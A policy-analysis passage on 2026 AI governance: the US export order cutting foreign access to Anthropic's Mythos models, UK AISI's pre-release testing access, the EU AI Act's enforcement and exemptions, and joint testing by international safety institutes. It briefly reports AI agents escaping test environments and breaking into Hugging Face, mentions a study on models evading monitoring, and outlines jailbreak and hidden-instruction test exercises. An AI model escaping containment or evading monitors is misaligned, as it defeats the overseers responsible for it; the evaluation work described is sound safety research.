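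In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. No other department had formally reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval.

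When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI, but Transformer described CAISI as only "peripherally involved". Chris Fall, who then headed CAISI, received a briefing on the model's abilities. By Transformer's account, however, the decision resulted from a contest for influence among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

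The two accounts are compatible if CAISI supplied an assessment and the people in charge gave it little weight. A short public summary of CAISI's findings would have been the simplest way to support Kessler's version, but in June the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its reports.

Officials have not fully explained why they changed their minds either. Lutnick's second letter refers to "significant progress" and to Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols for releases. An IT Pro headline at the time described the settlement as tighter safeguards and more early access for the US government. Such early access is close to what the executive order of 2 June had asked companies to offer voluntarily. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's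 senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, also asked about better rules. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also limited access to a model, though it received no letter. In late June the White House asked it to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it announced a first release to "trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step.

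Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo to employees in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had told the government the limited release was "not our preferred long term model". Officials later approved a wider release.

The request weakens the suspicion, which Just Security mentions, that the government singled out Anthropic because of an earlier quarrel. The two companies had models of similar ability, and in late June both ended up with a Washington-approved list of users. But the other company had been talking to the administration before the shutdown and got a request, while Anthropic got a legal order and lost all its customers for those models for two weeks. By mid-July the arrangement looked less temporary. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration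 was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The earlier quarrel was about Anthropic's limits on the use of its models. The company did not want the Pentagon to use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon would accept no restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Chatham House notes that no American company had received this label before. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September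 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. On that reasoning, a developer is a security risk because it has enough control over its models to enforce a safety limit. The government has not acted on this view consistently. By May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA to use Mythos against foreign targets. The presidential memorandum of 5 June nevertheless told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

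### What allies lost

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in early September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. The export order had lasted less than three weeks, but the EU waited about two months after it ended to regain access. Its talks with Anthropic had also been slow before the order.

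G7 leaders met in Evian, France, within a week of the shutdown. Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both attended, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive. Trump said after the meeting that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the White House and the company were working on a way to grade the severity of flaws in AI models. Officials at the summit also tried to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most capable models. Chatham House expects such a scheme to worry the countries left out, because attackers could use tools against them that their own defenders could not get.

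Security specialists made the same point about the ban itself, arguing in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. The argument is stronger for Mythos than for Fable. Anthropic had checked the organisations that received Mythos, and they were using it to repair their own systems, so cutting them off did little to keep the model from attackers. Fable was open to anyone, and if its safeguards really had failed, attackers could have gained as much as defenders from continued access.

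The order also worked against its own purpose in one respect. The stated worry was a weakness in a model's safeguards, but Lutnick's letter made no known exception for foreign safety bodies such as AISI, which is among the organisations best able to find such weaknesses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows that AISI was testing Mythos 5 again in July, so the interruption was short.

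### The House of Lords, 16 June

Four days after the shutdown, members of the House of Lords questioned a minister about it. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that the British government could do little. The minister said AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had used this early knowledge to advise British companies on protecting themselves. Asked about the order, the minister said only that the government was "in touch with the US Government" and watching the situation.

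One peer complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply, and that the White House had gone from no regulation of AI to total control. Another saw nothing sinister in the order, saying the Americans had found a security flaw, used the law they had, and cut off their own companies too. American users did lose access, but that was Anthropic's decision, not the government's.

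A peer pointed out that AISI had found ways around the model's safeguards in tests before the launch, and that Anthropic had released it anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent a dangerous release in Britain. The minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own fields. This does not address the request, because a regulator of banks or hospitals has no say over the release of a general-purpose model.

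AISI's finding and Anthropic's statement can both be true, since testers may find several weaknesses without finding one that defeats the safeguards in general. The difficulty with such a power would have been deciding how bad a weakness must be to stop a launch. In June Lutnick made that decision for the whole world without publishing a standard, but a British statute could at least require one.

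### AISI's access after the order

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

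Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, but its launch announcement gives a strong hint. It said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the American government to include foreign partners. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. A Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticizing Anthropic and noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

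Later in September it emerged that the White House had asked for new models to go to American testers first. Stan reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed it. An American official defended the request as the policy for "every new frontier model". But AISI had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so any such policy had not previously kept it out. American officials had either begun to enforce an old preference more strictly or made a new rule and described it as existing policy.

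Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | About the end of August | Yes |
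| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No, according to press reports |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | No, according to press reports |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | No, according to press reports |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | November | Yes |

When a model is on general sale, AISI can still test it after launch, as any customer can, but it has missed the chance to have weaknesses fixed first. Losing the test of Mythos 5.1 was worse, because the model had looser safeguards than the public ones and only approved American organisations could use it, so AISI had no other way to test it.

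Commentators on the Mythos 5.1 report understood AISI's position differently. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that a body which depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". He argues that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led group of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

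The Next Web suggested that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next model reached AISI in time. By that test, the next launch went badly for AISI and a later one went well. In October, as The Straits Times reported, the administration dropped its request. On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study based on pre-release testing. The study included an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

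AISI has regained access to Anthropic's strongest line of models, in a form that ordinary customers never get. McBride's prediction looks too gloomy for now. But the study does not show whether American testers went first, how much time AISI had, or what Washington expects in return. AISI lost access because of an informal request and regained it when officials withdrew that request, and nothing prevents them from making another.

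### The turn to sovereign AI

Britain was already seeking more independence before the shutdown. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that the £500 million Sovereign AI Unit existed to secure the country's ability to "access, shape and, where necessary, control" critical AI capabilities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The June debate covered a further £1.1 billion for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip.

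Peers disagreed about what the money should buy. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wanted a British model. He argued that the Turing could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using national data such as the BBC's and the weather service's. The minister thought Britain did not need its own version of everything and preferred to seek leverage by making some part of the AI supply chain that other countries can't do without, so that cutting Britain off would harm them.

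Each plan has a weakness. A model that cost millions to train might serve hospitals or government offices well, but it would be unlikely to match Mythos in cyber defence, where the June order did the most harm. Britain could deter a cut-off if it had leverage, but the government is still investing in start-ups that might one day provide it. When Lord Clement-Jones asked for a definition of sovereign AI, he received a list of five priority areas instead, ranging from efficient chips to AI for health.

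RUSI describes a third British effort, in which an industry coalition that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission has announced a technological sovereignty package, which includes a proposed law to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier AI needs. RUSI doubts such plans will bring real independence, but thinks the cut-off strengthened the political case for them by showing friendly countries that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight.

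Poorer countries, and some rich ones, have a cheaper option in open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once people have downloaded them. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. If the June order pushes more governments that way, it will have hurt another American aim, getting the world to use American AI. Those governments would also take on the security weaknesses that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

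Having a domestic model would help a safety body less than it would help a hospital or a ministry. AISI could examine a British model at any time, but it would still need Washington to let it examine American models before release. Attackers could also use those American models against British networks, whether or not AISI had examined them first.

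## The European Union's AI Office, its national security exemption and the pressure to compete

The European Union's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, a law adopted in 2024. It can demand information and access from developers and fine those that refuse. AISI had no such law to appeal to when it lost early access to several American models in September 2026. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, and the Act's definitions treat the two as the same body. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and runs the EU's effort to catch up in AI, so a strict decision about an American developer could hurt its work on both.

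### Duties for the most advanced models

The Act covers every company, foreign or European, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. They have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these partly as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is close to the Bletchley definition. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

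*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four extra duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the hardware that runs it against theft and tampering.

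*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists the risks that developers must address, including loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The EU has kept these risks under one law, while neither the British nor the American mandate covers all of them.

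Article 55 is short, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it writes a framework stating in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. Before release, the developer identifies the model's risks, runs evaluations, usually brings in independent evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter also defines "undue delay" in reporting incidents, giving developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Its weakness is that each developer proposes its own limits, so much depends on whether the Office has the expertise to challenge them.

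Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. Most of the relevant developers signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Powers that arrived a year after the duties

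These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

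Of the AI Office's powers, AISI and CAISI most obviously lack the power to evaluate models. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fine for refusing. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic gave a legal basis but almost no reasons. However, Article 92 does not require the Office to publish its findings, and confidentiality rules protect developers' trade secrets, so the European public may learn no more from an evaluation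 than the American public does.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the current text, shows that the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Office should hear of them early. But pre-deployment testing of the kind AISI does would probably still need the developer's cooperation. The right to examine models on the European market is also of little use when a model is not available there, as the EU found when it lost access to Mythos in June.

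### The exemption for defence and national security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. It also excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry, an intelligence service or a private contractor.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret the Act, gives the official reasons for the exemption. The EU treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The recital also describes international law as a better framework for the use of lethal force than a law about products, and notes that security services have their own operational needs and national rules. Governments were making part of this argument long before the Act passed. ECNL (2022), a European civil-liberties group, quotes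 a compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, that defended excluding military systems by citing national and common defence policy.

Vogiatzoglou recounts in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that negotiators settled the exemption's final wording only in the last stage of their talks, and doubts that it will hold in full. In earlier cases, the EU's highest court decided that EU law applies when a government protects national security by imposing duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. Only what the state does without involving a private actor falls outside EU law. On that reasoning, a company that a government orders to run a surveillance system might be subject to EU law, even though Article 2(3) makes no distinction between public and private bodies. The treaty argument therefore seems sound for armies but weaker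 for the companies that supply them.

The AI Act's national security exemption has drawn complaints from both the civilian and defence sides. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, one expert notes that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems, and that some European companies sell to both armies and police forces. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns defence officials that the exemption cannot fully insulate them from civil rules, because those rules shape the market they buy from.

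### One model, a company and a defence ministry

Suppose an American developer sells a model with systemic risk to businesses across the EU, and a member state's defence ministry also buys access to it.

The ministry's purchase doesn't reduce any of the systemic-risk duties the developer owes the AI Office. The exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, while these duties apply to the underlying model.

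The Act does not cover the ministry's use of the product to analyse intelligence or choose targets, even if the ministry modifies the product first. The Office cannot ask what the ministry does with the product or which safeguards it removed.

If the ministry then lends the system to the police to judge the reliability of evidence, the Act applies again, and the police must make sure the system complies. Such a tool counts as high-risk, a category with its own rules on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

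If the developer markets one system to both armies and hospitals, the whole system must comply because its purpose is no longer exclusively military, though the army's own use stays exempt.

The hardest case is a separate model that the developer trains for the ministry and sells to nobody else. Read literally, Article 2(3) exempts the application but not a general-purpose model supplied commercially in the EU. The ministry would answer that the Act must not affect its government's powers over national security, and the Commission seems very unlikely to dispute this.

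The exemption therefore limits the AI Office less than it might seem to, because the frontier models that armies use are mostly commercial ones. But the Office does lose information about how those models behave in military use. Suppose the ministry's targeting system began to act against its operators' instructions. The developer would have to report a serious incident involving its model only if it knew about it, and the Act doesn't require the ministry to tell the developer. National governments also hold the expertise on weapons. AISI can ask the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory for help with a biological or chemical test, whereas the AI Office depends on a member state being willing to lend it staff and share classified information.

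### The competitiveness campaign

In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued that the EU was falling behind in technology, partly because of its own rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were its next stage, and to its rules for general-purpose models. Later that year Draghi also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Meta complained that the Code of Practice created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

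The American government objected too. Lutnick's task list for CAISI, the American safety body, includes resisting the kind of law that its European counterpart enforces. In November 2025 Lutnick told EU ministers that a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on Europe changing its digital rules. His demand concerned digital regulation in general and came days after the Commission had proposed its amendments to the AI Act, so it cannot have caused them, although the pressure had been building all year.

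The Commission published those amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June 2026, as its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

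| Part of the AI Act | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Delayed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Moved mostly to the EU's machinery law |
| AI literacy of staff | Employers must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Systems already on sale got until 2 December 2026 |
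| Banned practices | Added systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| AI Office's control of AI systems | Extended, with new powers of inspection |
| Codes of practice | Commission assesses them but can no longer give them formal legal approval |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | Unchanged |
| Powers to investigate, evaluate and fine model developers | Unchanged |
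| National security exemption | Unchanged |

The companies got the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. The AI Office also gained power, and now has sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would include the leading chatbots. It may enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to comply. However, it can carry out these inspections only within the EU, and most of the leading developers do their research in the United States or China.

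So the pressure to compete mainly affected the rules about social harms. The EU kept its rules on biased hiring and policing tools but delayed them by 16 months.

### Simplification or weaker protection

Few people dispute the facts behind the argument for delay. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards were late. Member states were also late, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, though the deadline had passed the previous August, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet that cites the European Parliament's research service. Enforcing the rules on time would have required small companies to meet unfinished requirements, possibly with no national office to answer their questions. The Omnibus is also presented as delaying the rules without lowering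 the level of protection, and AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, agrees in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act's basic approach survives.

That is a good argument for moving the date, but it doesn't address the 16 extra months companies get to use an exemption in the original Act. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly, and the Omnibus makes clear that one unit sold before the deadline protects every later unit of the same type. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could go on selling it for years without meeting the requirements. Tools meant for public authorities must comply, but they have until August 2030.

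Critics can also point out that the delay rewards governments that missed their own deadlines, and that industry now knows a date in the Act can move. The rules for frontier models could come under pressure next. I don't think this is likely, because AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, which made those rules look more necessary. But European companies as well as American ones asked for a delay in 2025.

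### Enforcement by late 2026

One of those break-outs showed how little the AI Office knew. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, Yicai reported. It is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the incident. The Act's exclusion for testing before release might apply, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a break-in at another company looks very much like that.

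The AI Office got its enforcement powers days later and used them gently. The Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its legal powers when talks are not enough. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. If the August letters were of that kind, developers could decline to answer them.

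The Commission took a harsher tone in public. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Office appeared not to have fined any frontier developer or ordered a model off the market.

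The AI Office has too few staff for a tougher approach. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, put the new team at 38. AISI has well over twice as many technical staff. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

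Even with more staff, the Commission would find it hard to order a recall. A recall would take a leading model away from European companies and hospitals, much as Washington did in June, and would probably revive the tariff dispute. The Commission can more easily threaten fines and requests for access, which work best on developers that want to keep selling in Europe.

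## The international network of AI safety institutes and its members' mandates

The EU's AI Office belongs to a network of ten AI safety bodies that began work in November 2024. The network's members have learned a good deal together about testing models, but as a group they have shared little about the models that worry their governments most. Britain and the United States shared more with each other, at least for a few months in 2024.

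### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK government's official summary, lists the two institutes' plans to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and look into exchanging staff. They also intended to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts could limit this sharing because an institute often gets an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, and may then need the developer's permission to tell even a close ally what it found.

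By the end of the year, the institutes had tested two models together before release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). The second was OpenAI's o1. The NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lent specialists to the American team for that evaluation, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each time, the institutes ran "separate but complementary" tests, compared the model with the same older models, and gave the developer their findings before release.

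The hacking results are a good argument for having two testers. The American institute used 40 public challenges, and the British institute used 47, 32 of them private.

| Model | American set: model / best older model | British set, apprentice-level tasks: model / best older model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% / 35% | 36% / 29% |
| o1 | 45% / 35% | 36% / 46% |

The American and British results pointed in opposite directions for both models. The American gap for Sonnet was a single challenge, and NIST warned that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The o1 gaps were larger. A government that saw only the American figures might have concluded that o1 was a clear advance in hacking ability, while the British figures alone might have suggested a decline.

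The UK's AISI withheld its biology findings from both reports, so the only public biology results are American. Nobody has said publicly whether the American institute saw the British findings.

The institutes appear to have published no joint pre-deployment report since the one on o1 in December 2024. Instead, they have worked in parallel. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both bodies, each under its own agreement, tested the company's defences against jailbreaks before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This gives the developer two sets of findings, which the institutes may or may not share with each other. By September 2026 the White House was asking American companies to keep new models from AISI until American testers had finished with them, which would prevent joint testing.

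### From Seoul to San Francisco

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which governments released at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The American government hosted the network's launch in San Francisco six months later. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member and has not joined since.

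According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch, the American institute became the network's first chair, and governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, such as fake images and impersonation. The members also agreed on largely uncontroversial principles that settle very little: risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. At the launch, the American government also announced TRAINS, its taskforce on AI and national security.

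The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members qualified each one with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and promised to act only "in line with our mandates". Any member could therefore refuse to cooperate in a particular case without breaking its commitments.

### Three joint exercises

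The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, before the launch. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. One consisted of school mathematics problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would invent one. The third measured performance in 14 languages.

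*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how three governments tested the same model to see whether they would get the same result. Their mathematics scores initially differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the model's answers and the maximum answer length it allowed. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, in line with the American score of 96.4%.

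They could not fix the reading test in the same way, because nobody had made a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With the British team's basic instructions, it scored 73.3. This difference in instructions, which most readers of a test report would never notice, changed the score by more than nine points. A gap that large could decide whether a model passes a threshold in a government's rules.

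Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates to 10 February 2025. It tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The participants translated about 700 English prompts into up to nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking.

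Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In five languages, including Malay and Mandarin, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues warn that they relied mostly on a single run and on few human reviewers, so these findings are only indicative.

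In July 2025 the Network published a third exercise, its largest so far, on AI agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the strand on cybersecurity. For Singapore's strand, the participants prepared about 1,500 tasks in nine languages and about 1,200 simulated tools, such as a fake email system. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction.

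UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better of the two agents behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. The highest rates in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the fall is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. The two AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually too lenient. This may be the exercise's most useful result, because developers and safety bodies often use AI to grade tests when human reviewers are too slow and expensive.

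For the cyber strand, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on public hacking benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the text an agent could process and produce on each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, hardly helped. Faults in the test environment mattered more, since the agents ran into them on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. A tester who did not read the logs might have mistaken some of these failures for a lack of ability.

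None of the three exercises appears to have used an unreleased model. The first two used named models that anyone could download. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, do not name the six models in the third, but at least four had open weights. For the closed ones, they cite the developers' statements about language support, which suggests these were already on sale. The members were still cautious. Vij and colleagues name both of their models but do not reveal which got which score, although anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test and find out.

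The United States took part in the first exercise but is not listed among the participants in the other two. The second came out three weeks after Trump's inauguration, so the American absence began well before Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. The United States remained in the Network, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that the Americans attended the directors' meeting in July 2025. No official seems to have explained why they stayed out of the tests, though CAISI's small staff may be part of the reason.

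### The change of name

CAISI hosted the members in San Diego on 4 and 5 December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became "Network Coordinator". The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI, and gives the fullest public description of the renamed Network from that month.

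| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | Description, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "A common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" | "Shared scientific understanding" and recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do |
| Research | Risks and capabilities | The science of measurement and evaluation |
| Testing | Common best practices, joint exercises, sharing results of domestic tests | Best practices; exercises and domestic results not mentioned |
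| Interpreting tests | Shared approaches | Not mentioned |
| Reducing harm | Members "suggest solutions" to the risks | Not mentioned |
| Less developed countries | Share information and tools with countries "at all levels of development" | Not mentioned |
| Expected benefits | Wellbeing, peace and prosperity | Public trust, adoption, jobs and business growth |

The comparison is not quite fair, because all ten members agreed to the first text and the second is a British press release. An omission from a press release is weak evidence that the members dropped a task. Still, the stated subject of the Network's work changed from risks and mitigations in 2024 to capabilities in December 2025.

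The members' publications since then give a better idea of the new priorities. In February 2026 they listed eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, report their methods and uncertainties, check the logs, and consider different languages and cultures. They also left some questions open, including one that it would once have been odd for safety institutes to leave open, which was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm.

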